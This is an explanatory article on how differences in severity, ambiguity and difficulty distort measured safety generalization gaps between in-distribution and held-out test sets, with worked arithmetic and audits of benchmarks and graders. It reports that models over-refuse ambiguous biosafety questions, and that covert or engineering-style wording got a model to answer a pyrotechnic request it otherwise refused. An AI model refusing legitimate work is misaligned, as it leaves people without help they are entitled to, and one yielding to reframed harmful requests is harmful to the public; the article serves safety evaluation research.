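# Matching difficulty and harm severity between in-distribution and held-out safety test sets

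## How differences in content distort a measured generalization gap

Safety training teaches a language model to withhold help with harmful requests. The model starts as a base model, which is pretrained on a very large body of text and will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to a collection of prompts. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) follows this sequence for OpenAI's models. A popular alternative to reinforcement learning is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe,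 and raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one.

The effect can be large. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) began with versions of three open models without their built-in refusals. On three public benchmarks, these models gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of prompts. After standard DPO, the average rate of harmful answers was 23.5%.

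Developers cannot write a training example for every harmful request that users will think of, so a model's safety depends a good deal on how it handles requests unlike those it trained on. Researchers measure this with two test sets. The in-distribution set comes from the same source as the safety training data but is not used in training. It is typically a random sample that researchers set aside beforehand. The held-out set contains requests of a kind that researchers deliberately kept out of the training data, such as a whole category of harm or another team's benchmark. In a typical example, Kumar and colleagues cleaned and merged two public collections of answer pairs, trained on about 70% of the result, used 10% to choose a setting and kept 20% as an in-distribution test. They used the benchmarks AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI as held-out sets.

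A judge, nowadays usually another language model, then labels each answer as harmful or not. The share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer is the harmful response rate, and the generalization gap is a subtraction:

generalization gap = harmful response rate on the held-out set − harmful response rate on the in-distribution set

The in-distribution and held-out scores must use the same measure for their difference to be a generalization gap. On their in-distribution test, Kumar and colleagues report how often the trained model gives the safe answer in a pair a higher probability than the unsafe one (84% to 89% under standard DPO), but on the benchmarks they report harmful response rates. Each figure is informative, but subtracting one from the other does not give a generalization gap.

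The natural interpretation of a positive gap, that the model learned to refuse what it saw in training but did not generalize, rests on the assumption that the two test sets would be equally hard to handle safely if training had covered both. There is little reason to accept this assumption without checking it, because the sets often come from different authors who wrote them for different purposes.

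### Severity, ambiguity and difficulty

Three easily confused properties of a request matter most here. Severity is how much harm would follow if a model answered the request in full and someone used the answer. Ambiguity is the extent to which the request can be read as innocent as well as malicious. Difficulty is how likely a given kind of model is to answer the request unsafely.

A request can involve extremely severe harm and still be easy for a model to refuse correctly. For example, almost any safety-trained model will refuse the invented request "Give me a recipe for nerve gas, I want to release it in a train station," because the wording states the purpose unambiguously.

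A biosafety trainer might ask "What mistakes do new lab staff make when they culture anthrax bacteria?", and so might someone planning a weapon, so the request is ambiguous as well as severe. Its difficulty depends on the model. Some models refuse nearly every request related to a dangerous organism, whoever is asking. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, put the same 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. An ambiguous biology question is easy for a model near the top of that range to refuse, but refusing it leaves the biosafety trainer without an answer.

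A third request shows the opposite pattern: "My thesis is due tonight and six survey answers are missing. Fill them in with plausible numbers so the table looks complete." The harm is mild, and the request unambiguously asks for fabricated data, but it looks like an innocent office task, so a model may well comply. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested 16 models on requests for research misconduct. When the misconduct was worded as openly as possible, the models refused 90.5% of requests from naive or misguided users and 76.2% of those that expressed explicit misconduct, but only 71.6% of those that presented it as a shortcut under pressure. A user's motive is different from the severity of the harm, but the result is evidence against the idea that models refuse more as requests get worse.

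How openly a request shows its purpose has a large and reliable effect on refusals. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote each scenario at four levels of openness, and average refusal fell from 79.4% at the most overt level to 55.5%, then 45.4%, then 28.3% at the most covert. Yuan and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, though from a single case. OpenAI's o3, a model trained on refusals, refused a request that opened with the wish to light a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, but answered in full when the same quantities appeared as a dry engineering calculation. Both prompts sought the same information, so they differed in difficulty but not in how dangerous a full answer would have been.

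Difficulty depends on both the request and the model, whereas severity and ambiguity depend on the request alone. In Kumar and colleagues' results after standard DPO, AdvBench had the highest harmful response rate of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B (45.9%) and the lowest for Yi-1.5-9B (2.1%). Because difficulty varies by model, researchers who sort training data by difficulty tend to measure it on the model they are about to tune. Kumar and colleagues let that model answer each prompt before any safety training, then compute whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe or the unsafe reference answer. The closer it is to the unsafe one, the harder they consider the example. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also ranks training prompts by their hardness for the target model.

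### A gap that comes entirely from the mix

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of overt requests and 20% of borderline ones, and these rates are the same for requests from inside and outside the training source. In that sense, its training has generalized perfectly well. Now suppose we test the model on two sets of 1,000 requests each, with different mixes of overt and borderline requests.

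| | In-distribution set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Overt requests | 800, of which 16 draw harmful answers | 400, of which 8 draw harmful answers |
| Borderline requests | 200, of which 40 draw harmful answers | 600, of which 120 draw harmful answers |
| Harmful response rate | 5.6% | 12.8% |

The harmful response rate more than doubles on the held-out set, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. The whole gap is a composition effect, meaning that it arises because the two sets contain different mixes of requests. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would probably conclude, wrongly, that the safety training fails outside the training distribution.

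The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the arithmetic for separating such effects in 1955, for use on death rates, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set it out in modern notation. For each group of requests, take the difference between its shares in the two sets and multiply by the average of its two harmful response rates. The sum over groups is the part of the gap due to composition. Then, again for each group, take the difference between its two harmful response rates and multiply by the average of its two shares. That sum is the part due to different behaviour on requests of the same group. In the example:

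composition part = (40% − 80%) × 2% + (60% − 20%) × 20% = −0.8 + 8.0 = 7.2 points

behaviour part = 60% × (2% − 2%) + 40% × (20% − 20%) = 0 points

With only two groups, each with the same rate in both sets, the composition effect is the difference in mix (40 points) times the difference in difficulty between the groups (18 points), or 7.2 points. A larger test does not reduce this effect. With 1,000 requests in each set, 7.2 points is already more than five standard errors from zero, and 100,000 requests would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

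Two training methods evaluated on the same two test sets can also show different gaps for reasons unrelated to generalization. Suppose a new method halves the rate on borderline requests to 10% in both sets and leaves the rate on overt requests at 2%. The gap between the sets falls from 7.2 points to 3.2 because the model handles borderline requests better in both sets, not because it generalizes better.

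### Confounding

This problem is called confounding. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines a confounder as a factor associated with both the exposure and the outcome, which can make the two appear linked when they are not. For example, if people exposed to a chemical also smoke more, the chemical may seem to cause the diseases of smoking. In a safety test, the exposure is which set a request belongs to, and the outcome is whether the model answers harmfully. Borderline wording is a confounder if it is more common in one set and also makes harmful answers more likely. The difference in frequency and the effect on harmful answers are the two quantities multiplied above, so the distortion disappears if either is zero.

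The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a more everyday example of an association that appears in a whole population but in none of its subgroups. People who sleep in their clothes wake up with more headaches, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about safety prompts in *OpenSafeIntent*. When researchers draw benign, ambiguous and malicious prompts independently, the malicious ones may also be more technical and the benign ones easier, so researchers can't tell whether a model is responding to intent or to these other differences. The concern applies equally to comparisons between two test sets.

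A held-out set with too many overt requests can also distort the gap in the other direction, making the rate look better than it should and possibly hiding a real failure to generalize. Differences in the mix of cases can even reverse a comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early in the Covid-19 pandemic the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower in Italy within every age group.

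Kumar and colleagues published enough data to estimate the size of this effect roughly. They labelled every prompt with a category of harm. The categories that each held under 5% of the training prompts made up 14% of the training prompts in total, but 39% of the benchmark prompts. Under standard DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% on these categories and 16.5% on the others. If the benchmarks had had the training data's mix of categories, and behaviour within each category had stayed the same, the overall harmful response rate would have been about 3.3 points lower (the 25-point difference in mix times the 13.2-point difference in rate).

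The thinly covered categories may have a high rate because their requests are hard for any model to refuse, or because the model learned little about them in training, which is a failure to generalize. The category figures alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so it would be a mistake to subtract those 3.3 points as merely an effect of composition.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a loss of performance between two datasets into three parts: more frequent hard cases of a familiar sort, worse performance on similar cases, and cases that were rare or absent in the original data. The size of each part depends on which cases count as similar. A language model receives only the text of a request, with no information about which test set it came from, so if requests are described in enough detail, the part due to worse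 performance on similar cases shrinks to nothing. The whole gap is then attributed to composition, the mix of requests in each set. A composition effect is therefore always relative to the properties the researcher has chosen to hold equal.

Researchers cannot match the two test sets on the type of request, because they are testing how the model handles a type that was kept out of training. They should match the sets on severity, ambiguity and difficulty. They need to measure difficulty on a model without the safety training. If they use the safety-trained model, its failures on held-out requests will count as difficulty, and matching on difficulty will erase the gap they set out to measure.

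Choosing such properties also keeps the comparison feasible. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from training prompts and got scores of 0.964 to 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same test on two random parts of the training data gave 0.503. Cai and colleagues use this kind of classifier to find the cases that two datasets share, which are those it cannot confidently assign to either. If the classifier scored 0.998, there would be hardly any such cases. But two sets with very different texts can still contain many requests of equal severity.

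### Evidence on whether two sets are alike

Researchers can audit existing test sets by counting what they contain, from harm categories to near-duplicates. People, or a model with written criteria, can rate the severity and intent of each request, so that researchers can compare the spread of ratings in the two sets. Building a new test set by repeating the recipe of an old one shows how far scores move when the builders meant to change nothing. Testing models that lack the safety training under study gives a baseline rate for each set. Many models' answers to the same requests can be used to estimate each request's difficulty, provided the answers differ. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined 81 models and found three of four safety datasets saturated, with too little variation to analyse. Matched test sets are built to hold a property fixed, as when Weidener and colleagues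 pose one protein-design task for targets of rising biological risk. Reweighting counts some requests more than others until both sets have the same effective mix, which is possible only if every kind of request in one set also occurs in the other.

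## What audits of existing safety test sets show

The easiest way to check whether two test sets are comparable is to examine their contents. Researchers have done this for several widely used sets, often because they wanted to build a better one. Some of the differences they found are large enough to produce a sizeable gap in scores between two sets, even for a model whose safety training generalizes perfectly.

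### Requests that are only doubtfully harmful

Many requests in existing safety tests are ones that a reasonable developer might want a model to answer, which is why Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made a new set, *ClearHarm*. They point out that older sets often count requests for medical advice or for arguments in favour of extreme political opinions as harmful. Other requests are dual-use, meaning that someone with an innocent purpose might want much the same information. For example, StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks (rewordings and other tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse), includes a request for a bot that automates hate speech on social media. With the word "hate" removed, this is an ordinary programming request, and ChatGPT answered it in detail, but the resulting code would still be very useful to someone who wanted to spread hate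 speech.

To avoid such cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write requests that are useful only for causing harm. The resulting test set, ClearHarm, has 179 prompts about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. Jailbreaks were less effective at getting harmful answers from models on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, Do-Not-Answer or SORRY-Bench, though the team reported this finding without giving numbers.

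The description of ClearHarm as "more challenging" refers to the attacker's task. For the model, ClearHarm is easier than StrongREJECT because its requests, though severe, are unambiguous and low in difficulty. A researcher who trained on requests like StrongREJECT's and held out ClearHarm might therefore measure a small or even negative gap. Reversing the two sets would probably produce a positive gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, since ClearHarm is also entirely about weapons, and models may refuse those requests more reliably because developers put more effort into training on them.

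Even the basic label of safe or harmful is often open to dispute. Researchers train and test safety classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with these labels. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), six university students relabeled 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals for 72.5% of the prompts. The label went from safe to harmful for 15.2% and from harmful to safe for 12.3%.

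About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, meaning they used role-play, a cover story or some other disguise. The students changed 18.7% of the adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, but only 7.0% of the others.

The 27.5% figure covers only prompts chosen to be difficult, so it is not the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole. Ferrao and colleagues trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and chose prompts to which these gave, on average, a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Agreement on a random sample would surely be higher. The student annotators also disagreed among themselves. On prompts that more than one of them labelled, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so some of the changed labels are noise. There is modest evidence that the new labels are better on the whole, since a classifier trained on them scored 0.811 on held-out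 data, against 0.800 for one trained on the old labels for the same prompts.

The two kinds of mislabelling affect a harmful response rate differently. If an innocent request is labelled harmful, a judge who trusts the label will count a good answer as a failure. If a tenth of the held-out requests are mislabelled this way and none of the in-distribution ones are, a model that answers every innocent request and refuses every harmful one will show a 10-point gap between the two sets. If a harmful request is labelled safe, it is left out of the harmful test set. Since the students found this error mostly among disguised requests, the harmful requests that remain are probably easier to refuse than the ones left out.

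### Working code and security knowledge

Two test sets can cover the same topic but contain requests for very different kinds of help. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) argue that tests of malicious coding mix requests for working software ("write a keylogger") with requests for knowledge ("explain how a keylogger works"). They had five language models sort 3,133 prompts from four public sets into these two kinds, and gave each prompt the majority label.

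Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, later extended the work to 6,675 prompts from eight sets and replaced four of the five judges, one of them with a newer version of the same model. The new panel gave 94.45% of the shared prompts the same label as the old one, so the sorting seems to depend little on which models do it, although the researchers didn't check either panel against human raters. The larger bank has 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests, with only four prompts left unresolved. The sets differ enormously in their mix. (The eighth contributed only ten prompts and is not in the table.)

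| Set | Prompts sorted | Share asking for working code |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 100% |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 100% |
| RedCode | 160 | 100% |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 99.9% |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 71% |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 39% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 24% |

The figure for CySecBench is probably too high for the full set of 12,662 prompts, because Young and Moody first filtered them for wording such as "write" or "generate", which favours requests for code.

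This mix matters because models apparently treat the two kinds of request differently. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, cite their own unpublished study of thirteen models specialised for coding. Every model refused knowledge requests more often than code requests, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

These figures and the table give a rough idea of how much the mix of requests could matter. Suppose a team trains a coding model on requests like AdvBench's, 24% of which are code requests, and holds out RMCBench, where all of them are. Even if the model refuses each kind of request at the same rate in both sets, its overall refusal rate will fall by 76% of the difference between its rates for the two kinds. That is about 3 percentage points for the model with the smallest difference and 55 for the model with the largest.

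The upper figure may be an overestimate. All 388 knowledge requests that Young and Moody prepared for their unpublished study come from AdvBench, but only 129 of the 1,554 code requests do. Unless the study compared the two types within AdvBench alone, some of the difference between them may be due to the source. Researchers have found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most popular safety sets, use unusually overt wording, which makes their requests easier to recognise as harmful.

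Young and Moody consider a request for code more severe than a request for an explanation, because malware can run as written, whereas someone still has to apply an explanation. If they are right, these coding models refuse the more dangerous kind of request less often. Their review covers thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, each containing between 100 and 12,662 prompts. They did not pool the published refusal rates because they thought the sets and the methods of judging answers differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

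### Gaps between categories of harm

Some researchers try to measure generalization within a single benchmark by comparing a model's scores on different categories. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, covering nine areas such as jailbreak robustness, privacy and safety alignment. Within each test, they subtracted a model's score in its worst category from its score in its best, and they call the average of these differences the "average generalization gap". The gap was 47.0 points for jailbreak robustness and 16.8 points for safety alignment, which covers responses to harmful requests. They conclude that safety training resembles overfitting, in that models learn to refuse the kinds of requests they were trained on but do badly on others.

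That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the number, because the calculation doesn't take into account what the models trained on. Kumar and colleagues knew how much training data each category had, but even they could not separate the effect of having little training data from the effect of requests that are hard for any model to refuse. To decide between these explanations, a researcher needs to know how a model without the safety training handles the same requests.

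Compliance rates commonly differ widely even between closely related topics. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), a study of open-weight models, divides each of seven domains of harm into sub-topics. Within the labour domain, the rate at which models complied with harmful requests ranged from 0% on migrant workers to 84.4% on worker surveillance. Within scientific fraud, it ranged from 36.7% on grant fraud to 86.7% on citations. The smallest range in any domain was 20 percentage points. Uneven training could explain part of this variation but seems unlikely to explain all of it. If a researcher held out one labour sub-topic and trained on the rest, the measured gap between the trained and held-out sub-topics could depend heavily on which one they held out.

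Deniz and colleagues' other results are also hard to reconcile with their interpretation, because large differences between categories evidently arise even on tests where safety training is not the main issue. Their adversarial robustness tests use tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence whose wording has been subtly altered. These tasks have little to do with refusing harmful requests, yet the average gap between the best and worst categories was 35.8 points, more than twice the gap for safety alignment. For hallucination, which covers factual accuracy, the gap was 28.1 points.

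The gap between the best and worst category scores is also biased upward, because it can never be negative and chance alone will make it positive. Suppose a test has ten categories of 50 requests each, and a model's true rate of safe responses is 90% in every one. The standard error of each category score is about 4.2 points, and the expected range of ten independent, normally distributed scores is about 3.1 standard errors. On average, the best category will score about 13 points above the worst, even though their true rates are the same. Averaging over more models does not remove this bias, because the error has the same sign for all of them. The bias is larger for tests with many small categories, which makes it risky to compare the nine areas with one another.

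The study shows convincingly that a single safety score can hide a lot of variation, but it cannot show what causes that variation. Grok 3, for example, scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others.

### Sets chosen because models failed on them

AI developers increasingly test their models on requests chosen to be difficult, since the models now handle most older test requests well. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its older standard tests had become "relatively saturated". The new benchmarks use challenging conversations from real use and were built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same account.

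Choosing requests that an older model failed on produces high error rates. It also tends to make a new model look safer than the older one, even if it is not, because of regression to the mean.

Consider, for example, a pool of 10,000 harmful requests and two equally safe models, one old and one new. Each model gives harmful answers to 40% of the 1,000 hard requests and 2% of the 9,000 easy ones. Within each group, each model fails at random, independently of the other. A developer runs the old model on the whole pool and builds a test set from the requests that it answered harmfully.

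| | Hard requests | Easy requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Old model's failures, which become the test | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| New model's failures on that test | 160 | about 4 | about 164 |

The old model's harmful response rate on this test is 100% because the developer chose only requests that the old model had failed on. The new model's rate is 28%. The old model failed on these requests partly because many of them are hard and partly by chance. The new model faces the same hard requests, but they weren't selected for its own chance failures.

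Running the old model again would correct the comparison if its failures came from the randomness with which language models usually choose words. The second run would then give it a rate of about 28% too. But the old model might have consistent weaknesses, such as failing every time a prompt uses a certain style of phrasing. In that case, a second run would reproduce most of the failures, and a new model with different weaknesses would still look much safer.

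The same selection can create an apparent generalization gap between two sets from the same source. If the developer uses the 580 failures as the held-out set and a random sample of the pool as the in-distribution set, the new model's harmful response rates will be about 28.2% and 5.8%. The 22.4-point gap arises because 69% of the selected requests are hard, compared with 10% of the pool.

Selecting both sets in the same way can still distort the comparison between them. Suppose the in-distribution set comes from a second pool, in which only 100 of the 10,000 requests are hard. Before any selection, the new model's failure rates are 5.8% on the first pool and 2.4% on the second, a difference of 3.4 points. If the developer keeps only the old model's failures from each pool, the rates become 28.2% and 8.4%, a difference of almost 20 points. The difference grows because a much larger share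 of the old model's failures in the easier pool were chance failures on easy requests, which the new model handles well.

How much this affects OpenAI's published results is unclear. If regression to the mean dominated these results, newer models should score better, but often they do not. Between GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of safe responses on the Production Benchmarks rose from 83.6% to 87.8% for self-harm, but fell from 92.3% to 82.7% for hate and from 84.4% to 70.3% for gore. OpenAI does not specify which "existing models" produced the failures. If they were all older than the models in the comparison, the selection may have affected those models about equally. If they included GPT-5.3 Instant, the selection favoured GPT-5.5 Instant, which would make its statistically significant declines from GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content more worrying.

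The direction of the bias is clearer in one of the jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to defeat past GPT models. It reports lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol than for Astra, and says this is expected given how it made the prompts. Some of Astra's advantage on this test is therefore probably due to selection. Astra also did better than earlier models on a second test, which is better evidence of real progress because the attackers converse with the model under test and adjust their strategy to its answers, rather than relying on a fixed list of prompts that worked on its predecessors.

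Half of the prompts in the first test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, an approach other developers could usefully copy. Because both halves had the same purpose and the same kind of target, the difference in results between them measures generalization better than a comparison of two unrelated benchmarks. It would still be misleading if one attacker were stronger than the other.

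A test set that its makers consider harder can also be easier for a model. One example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card's appendix, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests in the standard evaluation and 99.14% in the higher-difficulty one. The summary attributes the lower standard score to a category that only the standard set contains, illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of those requests, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed on fewer than 5%.

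The other figures in the summary allow a rough check of this explanation. Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% on the standard set, 1.43 points more than Mythos Preview, and the summary attributes almost all of that difference to the substances category. If the category accounts for the full difference, it is responsible for 1.4 to 1.8 of the 2.16 points by which Mythos Preview fell short of a perfect score. Without it, Mythos Preview would have scored about 99.2% to 99.6% on the standard set, slightly higher than on the harder one. The explanation therefore fits these figures, and a single category containing at most about 7% of the requests was enough to make Mythos Preview score lower on the standard set than on the harder one.

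Comparisons between system cards from different months have the same problem, because developers keep revising their tests. The substances category was new in the Mythos Preview card, and Anthropic had also split one older category and merged two others. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated part of its test suite to keep multi-turn evaluations in line with new threats. A developer can keep such comparisons fair by rerunning the older models on the revised set, provided it did not choose the new requests from those the older models had failed.

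## Rating the severity and intent of requests

Audits can show that two test sets contain different kinds of requests, but not which set is more severe. Comparing severity requires rating each request, which means deciding what to rate, what scale to use, who should do the rating, and what to do when raters disagree.

### What to rate

A rater can judge the wording of a request, the answer a model gave, or the most harmful answer that would fully satisfy the request. These ratings can differ a lot. In one Microsoft study, human annotators rated a one-sentence remark about the thumbscrew, an early modern torture instrument, as safe, but gave the model's reply a medium violence rating because it described how the device crushed fingers.

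Ratings of actual answers are useful for comparing models. Yuan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 620 prompts related to biological risks and graded the severity of the answers judged unsafe. Of these unsafe answers, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's were in the top two of four severity levels. Both models received the same prompts, so this difference comes from the models.

For the same reason, researchers shouldn't use such ratings to match test sets. Matching on them could hide a failure to generalize, as could matching on difficulty measured on the safety-trained model. Matching needs a rating that doesn't depend on the model under test, and rating the worst full answer provides one. But raters have to imagine this answer, which can take expertise in fields such as chemistry.

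### Three severity scales

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's content-moderation service, rates text from 0 to 7 in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) merges these levels in pairs to get safe, low, medium and high. OpenAI's grader, which Yuan and colleagues used, is a reasoning model that identifies the main type of harm in an answer, assesses its likelihood and severity, and combines the two into a score from 0 to 3. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate requests from 0 to 10 for a test of models that read both images and text.

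| | Azure, merged | OpenAI's grader | MME-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Requests and answers | The model's final answer | The request |
| Range | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| What raises the score | More explicit or detailed content in one of four categories | Worse or likelier harm | Irreversible harm (4–6), then death or disaster (7–10) |

One of the MME-Safety requests is for code that hijacks a program by manipulating the return addresses in its memory. MME-Safety scores it 6, which counts as medium harm. On the Azure scale it would probably score 0, because it contains no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. OpenAI's grader could score it only after a model had answered. A refusal would presumably get 0, a classroom example perhaps 1, and a working attack on real software 2 or 3.

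The scales can also rank requests differently. In another example from Hu and colleagues, a user mentions enjoying handcuffs and other bondage equipment, and the model replies with detailed safety advice. The annotators rated the message medium and the reply high. On a scale based on lasting injury and death, the message would probably score far below the hacking request. A conversion table can't resolve a difference in ranking, so researchers need to rate both test sets on the same scale.

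The levels on OpenAI's scale can also overlap. Yuan and colleagues describe harm as negligible if it is extremely unlikely and high if the worst case is severe, so a vague textbook account of nuclear weapons could meet both definitions. The grader's instructions contain only the names of the four levels, so the model has to decide such cases itself. Combining likelihood with severity makes sense for estimating risk, but it is awkward for matching, because a rare but catastrophic harm can get the same score as a common but minor one.

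Shi and colleagues kept severity separate from wording by having GPT-4o score only plainly worded versions of each request and giving the disguised versions the same score. This is close to what matching requires, although a disguise can change the request itself. For example, one disguised request pairs a picture related to gambling with a question about which AI algorithm would perform the activity best. Answering that fully may well do less harm than fully answering the plain request behind it.

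To check GPT-4o's severity levels, 35 people labelled 20 samples each. The levels matched their majority vote 93.89% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.901). The check apparently compared rankings of requests rather than raw scores, so it is better evidence that GPT-4o ranks requests correctly than that its scores are right.

The 17 models in this test gave harmful answers most often to the mildest requests. The rate was 30.6% for severity 1–3, 23.2% for 4–6 and 23.7% for 7–10. If these rates applied to both test sets, the rate of harmful answers would be about 7 points higher on a held-out set of mild requests than on an in-distribution set of medium ones. Severity may not be the cause, though. Rates also varied by topic, reaching 36.8% for economic harm, so two sets matched only on severity could still differ greatly in content.

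### Microsoft's paired study

Hu and colleagues rated both the prompt and the answer in 1,250 exchanges, which lets readers see how the two are related. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover the four Azure categories and all four severity levels. GPT-4 answered 289 of the prompts and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961, both with content filtering turned off. The annotators then rated prompts and answers independently of each other in every category. An exchange's overall severity is its highest rating in any category.

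Two annotators independently labelled 571 of the exchanges and resolved their disagreements by consensus with two other reviewers. One of the two annotators then applied the resulting guidance to the remaining 679, so more than half of the labels rest on one person's judgement. The team did not report how often the first two annotators agreed, so readers cannot tell how noisy those labels are.

| | Answer less severe than prompt | Equally severe | More severe |
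|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (854) | 763 | 83 | 8 |
| Safe prompts (396) | not possible | 364 | 32 |
| All prompts (1,250) | 763 (61.0%) | 447 (35.8%) | 40 (3.2%) |

The overall reduction rate of 61% makes the models look worse than they were because it includes safe prompts, whose answers cannot be less severe than the prompts. Among harmful prompts, 89.3% of answers were less severe than the prompt. The harmful response rate was 12.8%, with 109 of the 854 harmful prompts drawing an answer rated low severity or higher.

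Another 32 harmful answers came from safe prompts, as with the thumbscrew. Of these, 29 were rated low and three medium. In the other eight escalations, the prompt was already harmful, and the model answered on topic but went further than the prompt had. A test made up entirely of harmful requests would miss the escalations from safe prompts, which accounted for 23% of all the harmful answers in the study.

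Sexual content was the most likely to carry over from prompt to answer. Of the 189 prompts with harmful sexual content, 47 (24.9%) received an answer that also contained it. The rate was 11.3% for self-harm, 8.3% for violence and 7.3% for hate. The rate for sexual content was statistically significantly higher than each of these, though its difference from self-harm is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 24 percentage points. In 36 of the 47 cases where sexual content carried over, the answer was exactly as severe as the prompt.

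It isn't clear that topic alone explains this difference, and a researcher who trained a model on hate and held out sexual content could easily mistake it for a failure to generalize. The annotators rated 57% of the harmful sexual prompts as high severity, compared with 46% for violence, 32% for self-harm and 29% for hate, and the comparison does not adjust for severity. The scale may also be stricter about sex. If detailed safety advice for consenting adults counts as high severity, some of the persistence may be behaviour that the developer intended.

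Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 600 public prompts and six models, with GPT-5 as the rater. Answers to harmful prompts were less severe 86.6% of the time, and sexual content again persisted most, at 27.1%. But the rate for violence was 20.6%, far above the 8.3% in the human-rated data. The different prompts and models could explain this gap, but so could rating errors by GPT-5.

### How grader errors can create a gap

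To measure such errors, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 rate the original 1,250 exchanges and compared the results with the human labels. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each severity level, in which a rare level counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a level is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the grader's labels for that level that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the grader finds.

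Macro F1 on prompts was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 0.745 for GPT-5. On answers, it was only about 0.36 for both, and adding examples from the study's data to the instructions raised it to at most 0.39. Accuracy on answers was above 93%, but so few answers were harmful that labeling every answer safe in every category would have given 97.1% accuracy, higher than either model's.

The low scores on answers partly reflect how rare harmful answers are. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 4% of safe prompts and 5% of safe answers, but its precision in detecting harm fell from 82% on prompts to 23% on answers because far fewer answers were harmful. The fall in recall, from 92% to 48%, is more worrying because rarity doesn't explain it. Part of the reason may be that the harmful answers were milder than the harmful prompts, and mild harm is harder to spot.

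The violence ratings show how much severity can matter. The published figures imply that GPT-5 missed 10 to 12 of the 22 answers that humans had rated low, but at most one of the 10 they had rated medium. These numbers are small, but a pattern like this can produce a gap by itself. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the requests in both test sets, and a grader catches half of the low-severity ones and 90% of the medium ones. If 80% of the harmful answers are low in the in-distribution set and 20% are low in the held-out set, then:

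measured rate, in-distribution = 20% × (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%) = 11.6%

measured rate, held-out = 20% × (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90%) = 16.4%

The gap of 4.8 points comes entirely from the grader.

False alarms can distort results even more. Human annotators found more answers with harmful sexual content (58) than with harmful violence (33), but the GPT-5 grader found the reverse (47 and 139). It flagged as violent 118 answers that humans considered safe. Across all categories, nearly half of the grader's errors on answers involved educational or similar framing, and most of the rest were safe answers that contained words associated with harm. A model that answers safely could therefore get a high harmful response rate on a held-out set with many history questions.

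Graders can also distort the request ratings that researchers would use for matching. The annotators rated 108 prompts as high severity for sexual content and 106 for violence. The published precision and recall imply that DeepSeek rated 59 as high severity for sexual content and 116 for violence, while GPT-5 rated 93 and 123. A researcher who relied on either model would think that the violent prompts were more often severe, and might create an imbalance while trying to correct one that did not exist.

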